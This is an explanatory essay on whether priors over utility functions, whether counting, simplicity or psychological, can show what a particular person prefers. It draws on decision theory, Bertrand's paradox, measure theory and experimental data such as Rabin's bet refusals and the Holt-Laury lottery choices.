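# Whether priors over utility functions can tell us what a particular person prefers

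## What is a prior over a person's utility function?

A utility function describes what an agent prefers by giving each outcome a number. The agent prefers the option with the higher expected number, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers, each weighted by its probability. There are infinitely many utility functions, and the choices that anyone has seen a person make are always compatible with more than one. To say what a particular person prefers, an observer therefore needs some opinion about which functions are more likely before looking at what that person does. Statisticians call such an opinion a prior.

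People disagree about where this prior should come from. Some start from the set of all possible utility functions and argue that if functions of a certain kind make up only a tiny part of it, a given person probably does not have one. Others reply that nobody acquires preferences by drawing a function at random, and that the prior should be based on knowledge of human psychology. Judging between these views requires a clearer idea of what the numbers in a utility function mean.

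### Numbers for preferences

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions when results are uncertain, because the choice also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She would most like to be dry with her hands free, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, her ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella is better, by 4.4 to 4.

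Preferences over gambles show how far apart a person's options are on a utility scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery. If that happens at a chance of three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

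The ends of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, instead of 0 and 1, Bangkok is 4, and every number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one. Both functions describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. In general, adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive constant does not change the preferences it describes. So one person's 10 is not comparable with another's, and a hypothesis about someone's utility function covers every rescaled copy of it.

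John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 exactly when such a function exists. Four conditions, or axioms, are necessary and sufficient:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
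- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third option.

In this account, a person's utility function is just a numerical summary of their preferences. It doesn't measure pleasure or self-interest, so someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner can have one too.

### Shapes

Debates about priors usually concern a shape, meaning a property that many utility functions share, rather than a single function. This report mostly uses four shapes, which are easiest to show with money as the outcome.

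A linear function gives every extra dollar the same value, so the agent ranks bets by their average payoff. A concave function gives each extra dollar less value than the one before, which makes the agent averse to risk. Daniel Bernoulli described such a case in 1738, writing that a rich man, but not a pauper, could reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A bounded function has a floor and a ceiling that no outcome passes. Suppose that ruin is worth 0, the ceiling is 1 and the agent's present state is worth 0.6. An even gamble between ruin and a prize is then worth at most 0.5, so she refuses it however large the prize. A function may also be highest at the status quo, so that every change lowers it. Few people feel this way about money, since they would have to turn down gifts, but someone might more plausibly feel this way about the street she grew up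 in.

A function can have more than one of these shapes. For example, one that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling is both concave and bounded. Any permitted change of scale preserves these shapes, as it must preserve any property that describes preferences. But rescaling can change whether a function is positive everywhere, so that property carries no information about what an agent wants.

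### Anna refuses a bet

Anna turns down a bet on a fair coin in which she would lose 100 dollars or win 110. The bet gains 5 dollars on average, so an agent with linear utility who made no mistakes would take it. Refusing makes sense for an agent whose utility for total wealth curves so sharply that winning 110 dollars would add less utility than losing 100 would take away. We can call such utility clearly concave. After seeing Anna refuse, how confident should an observer be that her utility is clearly concave?

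The prior odds are how many times likelier the hypothesis is than its denial before anyone looks at what Anna does. If two thirds of the people in her city have clearly concave utility for money, an observer who relies on that share, called the base rate, starts at odds of 2 to 1.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence. Suppose that people with clearly concave utility refuse this bet 90% of the time and everyone else 30% of the time, perhaps because some of them distrust the coin or misread the offer. Refusal is then three times as likely if Anna's utility is clearly concave as if it is not. That ratio is the Bayes factor, and the rule for combining it with the prior is a multiplication:

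posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The posterior odds come out at 6 to 1, which raises the probability that Anna's utility is clearly concave from 67% to 86%.

A second observer might start at odds of 1 to 1,000 that Anna's utility is clearly concave. He sees the same refusal and agrees that it is three times as likely if her utility is clearly concave, so his odds rise to 3 to 1,000. The probability has tripled but is still about 0.3%. Both observers read Anna's refusal correctly and did the arithmetic correctly, so their disagreement comes entirely from their different starting odds.

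The factor of three is an assumption for the example, and there is good reason to think it too generous. Take logarithmic utility, a standard concave function on which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. An agent who has it refuses Anna's bet only if her total wealth is below 1,100 dollars. To refuse when richer, she needs a function that bends far more sharply. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that if she refuses at every level of wealth, each further 210 dollars must cut the value of an extra dollar to at most ten elevenths of what it was. Once she is 21,000 dollars richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth as much to her. Such a person would also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum at all, as Rabin (2000) points out in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*. Hardly anyone would refuse every such bet,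 yet refusals of small favourable bets are common even among the rich. Collins, in *anomalies in expected utility theory*, cites a refusal rate of 71% among clients of a bank's private wealth division whose median wealth was above 10 million dollars.

Rabin's preferred explanation is loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. If losses count double, losing 100 dollars matters as much to Anna as gaining 200, so a possible gain of 110 is not enough for her to take the bet. Loss aversion is easy to confuse with two of the shapes above. A loss-averse person still likes gains, so her utility is not highest at the status quo. Her utility is also not a fixed concave function of total wealth, because the point from which she counts gains and losses moves when her wealth changes.

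In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations with 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% of whom refused a bet with equal chances of losing 10 euros and winning 11. The experimenters also measured the students' utility for money separately from their loss aversion, and found that utility was linear over these amounts and that losses counted about twice as much as gains.

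This matters for Anna because a Bayes factor depends on how often people refuse when the hypothesis is false. If 88% of people with linear utility refuse such a bet, then even a 100% refusal rate among people with clearly concave utility gives a factor of only 1.14. Anna's refusal would raise the first observer's odds from 2 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and would hardly change the second's. The experiment used stakes a tenth the size of Anna's and sampled mostly finance students, so the 88% figure may not apply exactly to her case. Still, the weaker the evidence from her choice, the more the conclusion depends on the prior.

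The prior odds might come from a counting prior, a simplicity prior or a psychological prior. A counting prior spreads probability evenly, by some measure, over all possible utility functions, so rare shapes get little, though it is hard to define an even spread over infinitely many functions. A simplicity prior gives more probability to functions with shorter descriptions. A psychological prior draws on what researchers have learned about human minds, including how often they have measured each preference in people. A survey might give odds of 2 to 1, while odds of 1 to 1,000 are easier to get by counting. Which of these priors, if any, should shape our belief about Anna?

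### Do people have utility functions at all?

Someone may object that a person has no utility function to put a prior over, because only agents who satisfy the axioms have one, and people don't satisfy them.

The best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In one version, a person first chooses between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars and a 33% chance of 2,500. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of 2,500 in the second. If u(x) is the utility of x dollars, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Both can't be true, so no utility function describes these people exactly.

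People's choices also depend on how the options are presented. When Bleichrodt and colleagues described the same final sums in two ways, 78% of the students chose the safe option if the bad result was described as a loss, and 62% did if every result was described as a gain. *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of shoppers who value a toaster more highly when a more expensive one is next to it, though most of them would deny that an option they won't buy should matter.

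One commenter in the discussion below that post says that a utility function can model any agent's actions. This is literally true but unhelpful. As another commenter observes, a function that gives every outcome the same number is consistent with whatever an agent does, and so is one that awards points for each act the agent happens to perform. Neither function predicts anything about Anna's next choice. Satisfying the axioms would not settle whether someone really has a utility function, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers argue that an agent whom a utility function can represent need not really have one, because other, less tidy representations fit the same preferences.

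So the objection is correct about exact utility functions, and an observer of Anna must be estimating something else. There are two candidates.

One is an approximate description of her choices, which combines a utility function with an allowance for error. Machine learning researchers often use a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably. The model supplies the kind of likelihoods that the example assumed. If Anna's utility is linear in dollars, the bet is worth 5 dollars more to her than refusing, and a β of about 0.17 per dollar makes the probability of refusal 30%.

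The weakness of the model is that human errors are not random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it misses systematic departures from the best choice, among them framing effects and loss aversion. In Anna's case that is a serious fault. Loss aversion pushes people towards refusal every time, and an observer who allows only for random slips will mistake the push for concavity. A reasonable prior for a person should therefore leave room for hypotheses such as "linear, but loss-averse", and for the possibility that no utility function fits her well. (Whether behaviour can separate a person's goals from her irrationality in pursuing them is a further problem.)

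The other candidate is what Anna would want on reflection, after noticing and resolving the conflicts among her choices. Several commenters on *Against utility functions*, another LessWrong post, defend utility functions in this spirit, as a standard for choice. They discuss a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. One commenter suggests that he wants intimacy and freedom all along and has not found out how to have both. If so, he may have consistent preferences despite his inconsistent choices. But some people's preferences may remain inconsistent even on reflection. Another commenter points out that plenty of intelligent people stand by choices like those in Allais's example even after someone has shown them the conflict.

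How useful Anna's refusal is as evidence depends on whether an observer wants to know how she chooses or what she would want on reflection. Rabin describes people who would turn down a single even bet to lose 100 dollars or win 200, yet would gladly accept a hundred of these bets together, since the chance of losing any money overall is about 1 in 2,300. Someone who sees this may come to regret refusing single bets, in which case her refusals would still be good evidence of how she chooses but poor evidence of what she wants on reflection. Base rates have the same limitation. A survey of choices directly measures how common a pattern of choosing is, but it shows what people would want on reflection only if they would stand by their choices.

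## Can "most utility functions" be given a definite meaning?

To give "most utility functions" a definite meaning, we have to choose a set of outcomes, a collection of candidate functions and a measure, which is a rule that gives each part of the collection a share of the whole. But reasonable-looking choices give functions with a certain shape very different shares, and mathematics alone rarely tells us which choices to prefer. Whether a small share would be evidence about a particular person is a separate question.

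### Concave functions on a grid

Suppose Anna can end up with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 dollars, and that she prefers more money to less. Her utility function has four increments, one for each extra 25 dollars, and it is concave if each increment is smaller than the one before. An observer with no opinion about which increments are larger might treat every reordering of them as equally probable. Statisticians call such increments exchangeable. Four different numbers have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and only one runs from largest to smallest, so 1 in 24 of these functions is concave. Another 1 in 24 is convex, with each extra 25 dollars worth more than the last, and the other 22 in 24 are neither.

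With n increments, the share of functions that are concave is 1 in n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing 100 dollars into steps of 10 dollars gives ten increments, so 1 function in 3,628,800 is concave. Steps of one dollar give a hundred increments, and the share falls to 1 in a number with 158 digits. An observer can therefore make concavity as rare as they like by dividing the same 100 dollars more finely.

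These figures are compatible because concavity at one-dollar steps is a much stricter condition than concavity at 25-dollar steps. Suppose all hundred one-dollar increments are exchangeable. Each 25-dollar increment is the sum of 25 of them, so the four 25-dollar increments are exchangeable too, and 1 function in 24 is still concave at 25-dollar steps. Nearly all of those functions have a small bump somewhere at the one-dollar scale, which nobody could detect from Anna's choices. By the same reasoning, half of all the functions make her prefer 50 dollars for certain to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, even though almost none are concave at one-dollar steps.

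The count also included only increasing functions. Five sums of money have 120 possible rankings without ties, and only one of them always places more money above less. Observers ignore the other 119 because they know that people like money, so the count already depends on some knowledge of psychology.

The probability that a utility function ranks the status quo highest also depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. If the utilities of m outcomes are exchangeable, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the status quo is best with probability 1/m. An observer who distinguishes ten possible futures for a street gets 1 in 10, and one who distinguishes a million gets 1 in a million.

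Even with the number of increments fixed, the spacing of the outcomes matters. The sums 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars also give four increments. Suppose an observer spreads probability evenly over all the ways of dividing the total rise in utility among these increments, which makes the increments exchangeable. Each gap between sums is ten times the previous gap, so the value per extra dollar falls as long as each increment is less than ten times the previous one. The probability of this is 10/11 × 100/111 × 1,000/1,111, or about 74%, compared with about 4% under the same rule on the evenly spaced grid.

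### Bertrand's paradox

Probability theorists have known about this kind of problem since 1889, when Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints evenly along the circumference, 1/2 if we pick the chord's distance from the centre evenly, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint evenly over the disc. All three seem fair ways of choosing a chord at random.

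The same thing happens with utility functions that differ in just one number. Let the utility of x dollars be x to the power (1 − r), where r is between 0 and 1. The function is linear when r is 0 and bends more as r grows. Now offer an agent a 50-50 gamble on 0 or 100 dollars. Her certainty equivalent, the sure sum that she likes exactly as much as the gamble, is

c = 100 × (1/2)^(1/(1 − r)) dollars.

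This is 50 dollars when r is 0, 25 dollars when r is 0.5, and only about 10 cents when r is 0.9.

An observer who knows nothing about the agent might spread probability evenly over r. The certainty equivalent is below 1 dollar whenever r is above roughly 0.85, so he gives this a probability of about 15%. Another observer might find sums of money easier to think about and spread probability evenly over certainty equivalents from 0 to 50 dollars. She gives a certainty equivalent below 1 dollar a probability of 2%. Both are describing the same functions, since every value of r corresponds to exactly one certainty equivalent, and they agree that an agent is as likely to have a certainty equivalent above 25 dollars as below it. Neither has made a mistake, but their estimates of how common extreme caution is differ by a factor of more than seven.

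### Can symmetry settle the matter?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question does have a single answer. The question doesn't mention the size or position of the circle, so he reasoned that the answer shouldn't depend on them. Only one distribution of chords stays the same when we rotate, enlarge or shift the circle, and it gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes also reported that he and a colleague threw straws at a circle on the floor and got chords that fitted this distribution.

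If similar requirements singled out one measure over utility functions, observers could agree on what "most" means. It is reasonable to require that rescaling a utility function, or counting money in cents instead of dollars, make no difference. But both observers in the example with r already satisfy these requirements. Changing dollars to cents multiplies every utility by the same constant, 100 to the power (1 − r), which doesn't change r, the agent's preferences, or the certainty equivalent as a fraction of the prize. The requirements therefore don't determine whether to choose 15% or 2%.

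Stronger requirements give definite answers but are harder to defend. If swapping any two increments on Anna's grid should make no difference, the increments are exchangeable and 1 function in 24 is concave. But this assumes that the first 25 dollars are no more likely to matter to her than the last 25, which anyone who has been short of money has reason to doubt. Requiring the same symmetry between tenfold steps instead gives very different results. Jaynes could ignore the circle's size because it was irrelevant to the question, but how much money someone already has may well affect what she would do with more.

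### Infinitely many outcomes

When there are infinitely many outcomes, no measure on utility functions satisfies the most natural symmetry requirement. An even spread should give a collection of functions the same share after one fixed function is added to every member, just as moving a region in ordinary space does not change its volume.

*Prevalence* (1992), by the mathematicians Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, explains why this is impossible. All the functions within a certain distance of a given function form a ball. In a space of infinitely many dimensions, this ball has room for infinitely many smaller balls that do not overlap, each with a quarter of its radius. The smaller balls must all have the same volume, because each is a shifted copy of the others. If the large ball has a finite volume, the smaller ones must have zero volume, since infinitely many equal positive volumes would add up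 to infinity. But in the function spaces that mathematicians usually work with, a sequence of small balls can cover everything, so the whole space would have zero volume. Otherwise, every ball has infinite volume, however small it is. Either way, we cannot say what share of the functions has a given shape.

Hunt and colleagues note that no probability measure on such a space meets even the weaker requirement that a collection with probability zero still has probability zero after a shift.

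Mathematicians therefore use other definitions of "most". The oldest is Baire category, which René Baire introduced in 1899. A set is nowhere dense if every neighbourhood contains a smaller neighbourhood with no members of the set. A property is typical, or generic, if the exceptions can be covered by a sequence of nowhere dense sets. This definition involves no probabilities, and its results can be very different from those of a probability measure. For example, the Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate exceptionally well, are typical in Baire's sense, but a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a Liouville number.

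Hunt and colleagues proposed a definition closer to probability, called prevalence. They call a set shy if some probability measure, concentrated on a compact set, gives probability zero to it and to every shifted copy of it. A property is prevalent if the exceptions form a shy set. In a space of finitely many dimensions, shy sets are exactly the sets with zero volume. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains that shyness extends the idea of zero volume to infinitely many dimensions, although volume itself has no such extension. Increasing functions need a modified definition because subtracting one from another doesn't always give an increasing function. The same paper describes such a definition for any collection that contains all the averages of its members.

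Baire category and prevalence sometimes disagree. Balka, Elekes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Singularity of maps of several variables and a problem of Mycielski* that a continuous function typical in Baire's sense sends almost all of its inputs to a set of values with total length zero, while a prevalent one does not. A more basic limitation is that neither definition gives an observer the number needed to set prior odds for Anna. Each can establish that a shape is negligible or that its absence is, but not that 1 function in 24 has it.

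A Gaussian process does give numerical probabilities, because it is a probability measure over functions. The utilities of any finite list of outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Whoever sets up the process chooses how closely the utilities of neighbouring outcomes are related, and this choice determines what a typical function looks like. Hunt and colleagues mention Wiener measure, the standard model of a randomly jittering particle, as suitable for some problems. With probability 1, a function drawn from this measure has no slope at any point. Another popular choice, the squared-exponential process, gives functions that can be differentiated any number of times, also with probability 1.

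### Most increasing functions are singular

Some theorems about typical functions would be very surprising as descriptions of people. In 1981, Tudor Zamfirescu proved that, in Baire's sense, most monotone functions are singular, which means their slope is zero everywhere except on a set of points with total length zero. Balka and colleagues credit Stefan Banach with essentially the same observation about continuous functions that strictly increase or decrease from one end of an interval to the other. They prove that most of these functions are also singular under a version of prevalence.

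The slope of a utility function for money is its marginal utility, the value per dollar of a little more money. If Anna had a singular utility function, her marginal utility would be zero at almost every level of wealth, yet she might still always want more. Kuba (2020), in *Increasing singular functions with arbitrary positive derivatives at densely lying points*, gives classic examples that are strictly increasing, including one by Riesz and Nagy. The slope of that function is zero, infinite or undefined at every point, so all of its rise takes place on a set of wealth levels with total length zero.

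A concave function that rises has a positive slope until it reaches its maximum, so it cannot be singular. Linear, logarithmic and square-root utility are therefore all exceptions by Zamfirescu's standard. That is little reason to stop using them, because money comes in whole cents, and at that scale a singular function can be indistinguishable from a smooth one.

The result also depends heavily on the initial collection. Hunt and colleagues list a theorem that almost every continuous function has no slope anywhere, in the sense of prevalence. Such a function does not increase over any interval, because increasing functions have slopes almost everywhere. If we start with all continuous functions, then, a typical agent has no range of wealth over which more money is always better. If we start with increasing functions, she always likes more money but has a marginal utility of zero almost everywhere.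 And if we start with concave functions, her marginal utility changes without jumps. This last case follows from a 1982 paper by Howe, *Most convex functions are smooth*, which Buczolich and Seuret (2017) cite in *Multifractal properties of typical convex functions*. (Turning a convex function upside down makes it concave.)

### Boundedness

Boundedness shows even more clearly how much can depend on the measure. Suppose Anna's wealth rises without limit in steps of 1,000 dollars, and we build her utility function by drawing a random positive increment for each step. If the increments are independent and all come from the same distribution, her utility function is unbounded with probability 1.

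Now suppose the average size of the increments halves at each step, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on. The expected total is 2. A positive quantity with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so her utility is certain to be bounded.

If we postponed the halving, we could not use choices over a limited range of wealth to distinguish the two measures. Suppose the increments follow the same distribution for the first million steps, which takes Anna to a billion dollars, and only then begin to shrink. The modified measure agrees with the first about every sum up to a billion dollars, yet it gives boundedness a probability of 1 where the first gives it 0. Treating all the steps alike doesn't avoid the issue, because it already implies that utility is unbounded. Infinitely many exchangeable positive increments always add up to infinity.

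### Priors in two elicitation methods

Researchers who build software to learn people's preferences have to choose a prior. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a uniform prior in a method for decisions with several criteria, such as ranking universities or selecting students. The method repeatedly asks a person which of two options she prefers and updates a distribution over her possible utility functions. Each function is a sum of one part per criterion, and each part is made of connected straight segments and never decreases. Before the person answers anything, the method spreads probability evenly over all the ways of dividing the total utility among the increases across these segments. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that there is not yet any reason to favour one function over another.

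This prior makes the increments exchangeable, so the factorial rule applies. The researchers consider one to five segments per criterion and choose the number by weighing the model's fit against its complexity. With one segment, every part is linear, while with five, 1 in 120 functions is concave on a given criterion. Two of their datasets have eight criteria, and with five segments per criterion, about 1 function in 43 quadrillion would be concave on all eight.

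To test the method, Wang and colleagues simulated people using utility functions whose curvature depends on a single number, drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. Positive values give concave functions and negative values give convex ones, so half of the functions are concave, compared with 1 in 120 under the paper's five-segment prior. Both distributions are uniform, but concave functions are sixty times as common in the first as in the second.

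The uniform prior also favours roughly linear functions, and more strongly as the number of segments grows. Random increments tend to average out, so a chain of many small ones stays close to a straight line. Suppose we applied the same prior to Anna's 100 dollars in one-dollar steps, with utility running from 0 to 1. The utility of 50 dollars would have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.05. A square-root function gives 50 dollars a utility of about 0.71, and under the prior, the probability of a value that high is below 1 in 100,000. An observer who adopted this prior to remain neutral would in fact be very confident that Anna is close to indifferent to risk over these sums. The effect is much weaker with five segments or fewer.

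The other method, in *Unstructuring User Preferences* (Domshlak and Joachims, 2012), uses a Gaussian prior. It describes options by yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a used car is fast or has had an accident. Every combination of attribute values gets a weight, and an option's utility is the sum of the weights of all the combinations it contains. Ten attributes require 59,048 weights. A user's statements, such as "I prefer this car to that one", rule out some sets of weights but leave infinitely many. The method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares that satisfies all the statements by a fixed margin. This is the most probable such set if each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero.

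Such a prior favours functions with small weights. A combination that the user's statements give no reason to value keeps a weight of zero, so the method treats her as indifferent to it. In an example with three statements about four attributes, only 8 of the 80 weights are nonzero. The technique that speeds up the computation also favours combinations of few attributes. If a user prefers a red car to a black one, the method tends to attribute this to the colour rather than to a combination of colour, engine and age. A simplicity prior also favours simple functions, but in a different way. Unlike the uniform prior of Wang and colleagues, which assumes that more is better on every criterion, this method's prior treats a user as equally likely to like or dislike an attribute until she says something about it.

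Domshlak and Joachims tested their method on the film ratings of 45 people, using preference statements that a learning program had extracted from the ratings. When the method took account of combinations of many attributes, its utility functions put about 27% of the pairs of films in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random guessing. The method made fewer errors when it was allowed to violate some of the statements. These results suggest that the prior is useful for this purpose, but they do not show that most utility functions have small weights. Domshlak and Joachims recommend the prior when we expect a person's utility function to have a compact form, and we would need knowledge of that person to justify the expectation.

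## Does the rarity of a shape count against a person's having it?

Suppose an observer has settled on a set of outcomes, a collection of candidate functions and a measure, and finds that few of the functions have a certain shape, S. He might then reason about Anna like this:

1. Only a small share of the possible utility functions have shape S.
2. Nothing we know makes some of these functions more likely than others to be Anna's.
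3. If nothing we know favours some possibilities over others, we should treat them all as equally likely.
4. So Anna's utility function probably does not have shape S.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Whether premise 1 is true depends on the measure, but we can grant it. Premise 3 is the principle of indifference, which works well in simple cases. If a stranger holds out a pack of cards face down, we give each card a probability of 1 in 52. The principle gives conflicting probabilities when people can describe the same possibilities in several ways, as with Bertrand's chords. But even an observer who accepts the principle and has somehow chosen a single measure needs premise 2, which is false for human beings.

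### What we know about human preferences

Some of Anna's preferences come from evolution, because animals that enjoyed injury or hunger would have left few descendants. Others come from her parents, her neighbours and her own experience. These influences make some utility functions far more likely than others, so hers was not drawn at random. Many of them also push different people toward similar preferences. For example, Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, mention the human sweet tooth, which may have helped our ancestors when high-calorie food was scarce and starvation was a greater danger than a sugary diet.

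We can see how much premise 2 leaves out by considering how Anna would rank twenty things that could happen to her tomorrow. Ten are pleasant, such as a good meal, and ten are painful, such as a broken arm. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten events fill the top half of her ranking, and only one of them puts every pleasant event above every painful one. An observer who used a counting prior would therefore be almost certain that Anna prefers some painful event to some pleasant one, even though nearly everyone prefers all the pleasant events to all the painful ones.

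Counting also predicts preferences for the status quo poorly. Bostrom and Ord describe a study in which researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, including the service they already had. If the utilities of the six combinations were exchangeable, about 17% of customers would like their own service best. But 60.2% of the customers with very reliable service chose to keep it, as did 58.3% of those with less reliable service. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

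Premise 2 is more plausible when a random draw really takes place. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, experimenters randomly gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group large chocolate bars for filling out a questionnaire, then offered everyone a swap. However many students preferred mugs, a random split into two equal groups should have left about half of all the students with the gift they liked less. But about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the students may have become emotionally attached to their gifts, which counting functions would not have revealed.

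If we know enough about psychology to exclude some utility functions, it is hard to see why we should ignore that knowledge when deciding how much probability to give the others. This objection applies to a defender of counting who removes the functions that people obviously don't have and then counts the rest. Most users of counting priors already do something like this when they assume that people prefer more money to less.

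### The measure-zero argument

An extreme version of the argument is that linear utility is so rare that nobody can have it. Suppose 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 100 dollars has a utility of 1. A linear function then gives 50 dollars a utility of exactly 0.5. If an observer spreads probability evenly over all the numbers between 0 and 1, the probability of exactly 0.5 is zero. In mathematical terms, this possibility has measure zero.

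However, the same is true of every other number in the range, including the roughly 0.71 that a square-root function gives 50 dollars. The observer gave a probability of zero in advance to whatever function best describes Anna. Since the argument would rule out every exact function equally, it gives us no reason to reject the linear one in particular.

If the observer compares linear utility with all its rivals together, his prior does give a probability of 1 that Anna's utility is at least slightly nonlinear. But this hardly matters, because people who call someone's utility linear usually mean that she ranks bets by their average payoff, or close to it. If we count any utility between 0.45 and 0.55 as close enough, the even spread gives approximate linearity a probability of 10%, the same as any other range of that width. If the observer instead applies an even spread to the hundred one-dollar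 increments, the probability rises to about two thirds. So a prior can give exact linearity zero probability and still imply that Anna's utility is probably close to linear. As we saw, the students in Rotterdam did have roughly linear utility over small sums.

Taking a probability of zero literally also makes learning impossible, because no Bayes factor can raise prior odds of zero. An observer who thinks that someone might have exactly linear utility should therefore reserve some probability for that function and spread the rest over the others. This can be reasonable, because people sometimes adopt exact rules. A professional gambler may decide to maximise her average winnings, and a donor may decide that saving ten lives is exactly ten times as good as saving one.

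A LessWrong post, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, discusses a moral version of linear utility, in which the value of an experience does not depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. The post argues that human values are complicated, so any abstract constraint as tight as linearity is probably wrong. This is better than a pure measure-zero argument because it makes a claim about people, but it is general enough to count against many other tidy hypotheses too.

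The post also offers more specific evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob are in danger and we can save only one of them. We then learn that a newly made copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet. The author thinks this is a reason to save Bob, because he would lose his only life and Alice would lose one of two. If the value of a life did not depend on what exists elsewhere, the copy would make no difference. Anyone who shares the author's judgment therefore has preferences that are not linear in this sense, and we can learn this without asking how rare linear functions are.

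### Ten choices between lotteries

We can also test a counting prior against data. For *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Holt and Laury asked students and business school faculty at three American universities to make ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid either 2.00 or 1.60 dollars, and the risky one paid either 3.85 dollars or 10 cents. In each choice, both lotteries paid their higher prize with the same probability, p, which rose in steps of 10 percentage points from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. The experimenters then picked one of the ten choices at random and played the chosen lottery for real money. According to Filippin and Crosetto's *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences*, this task is by far the most cited way of measuring risk attitudes in economics.

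In the first choice, the safe lottery pays $1.17 more on average, so only someone who loved risk would refuse it. The last choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. A person with linear utility chooses the safe lottery four times and then switches to the risky one. The more risk-averse someone is, the later she switches.

To get a prediction from a counting prior, we can give 10 cents a utility of 0 and 3.85 dollars a utility of 1. We then draw two numbers at random between 0 and 1. The smaller, a, is the utility of 1.60 dollars, and the larger, b, is the utility of 2.00. The expected utility of the safe lottery is p × b + (1 − p) × a, and that of the risky lottery is p. The safe lottery is therefore better when

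a / (a + 1 − b) > p.

Going from 10 cents to 1.60 dollars raises utility by a, and going from 2.00 to 3.85 dollars raises it by 1 − b. The left-hand side is the first gain as a share of the sum of the two. For a fixed gap between a and b, the uniform draw makes a equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and that sum, so the ratio is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true for every gap, so the probability that someone chooses the safe lottery is 1 − p.

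A person makes no safe choices if her ratio is below 0.1, one if it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to nine. So the counting prior predicts that 10% of people will make each number of safe choices from 0 to 9. Nobody should make ten, since that would mean preferring 2.00 dollars over 3.85 dollars. The table compares these predictions with Holt and Laury's results for the original payoffs and for payoffs twenty times as large, both with real money.

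| Safe choices | Counting prior | Original payoffs | Payoffs × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 10% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | 10% | 1% | 6% |

With the original payoffs, the prior is fairly accurate around the middle of the distribution. It predicts an average of 4.5 safe choices, and the actual average was 5.2. It also predicts that half of the participants will make at least five safe choices, and about two thirds did.

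The prior is much worse at predicting how much people differ. It implies that half of them will make at most two safe choices or at least eight, but only 6% did. It gives a 30% probability to making four to six safe choices, but 75% of participants did so.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain this bunching, because most participants were not choosing at random. Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would also average five safe choices and would seldom be far from that number, but she would almost certainly return to the safe lottery at some point after choosing the risky one. Only 28 of the 212 participants did this in the first round.

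The prior's success in the middle depends a lot on the payoffs that Holt and Laury chose, because the calculation uses only the order of the four sums, not their sizes. If the safe lottery paid $3.80 or $3.70 instead, the prior would still predict that 10% of people make no safe choices, although this would mean giving up at least $3.70 for a 10% chance of $3.85 and a 90% chance of 10 cents. A person with linear utility would choose the safe lottery in nine of the ten decisions.

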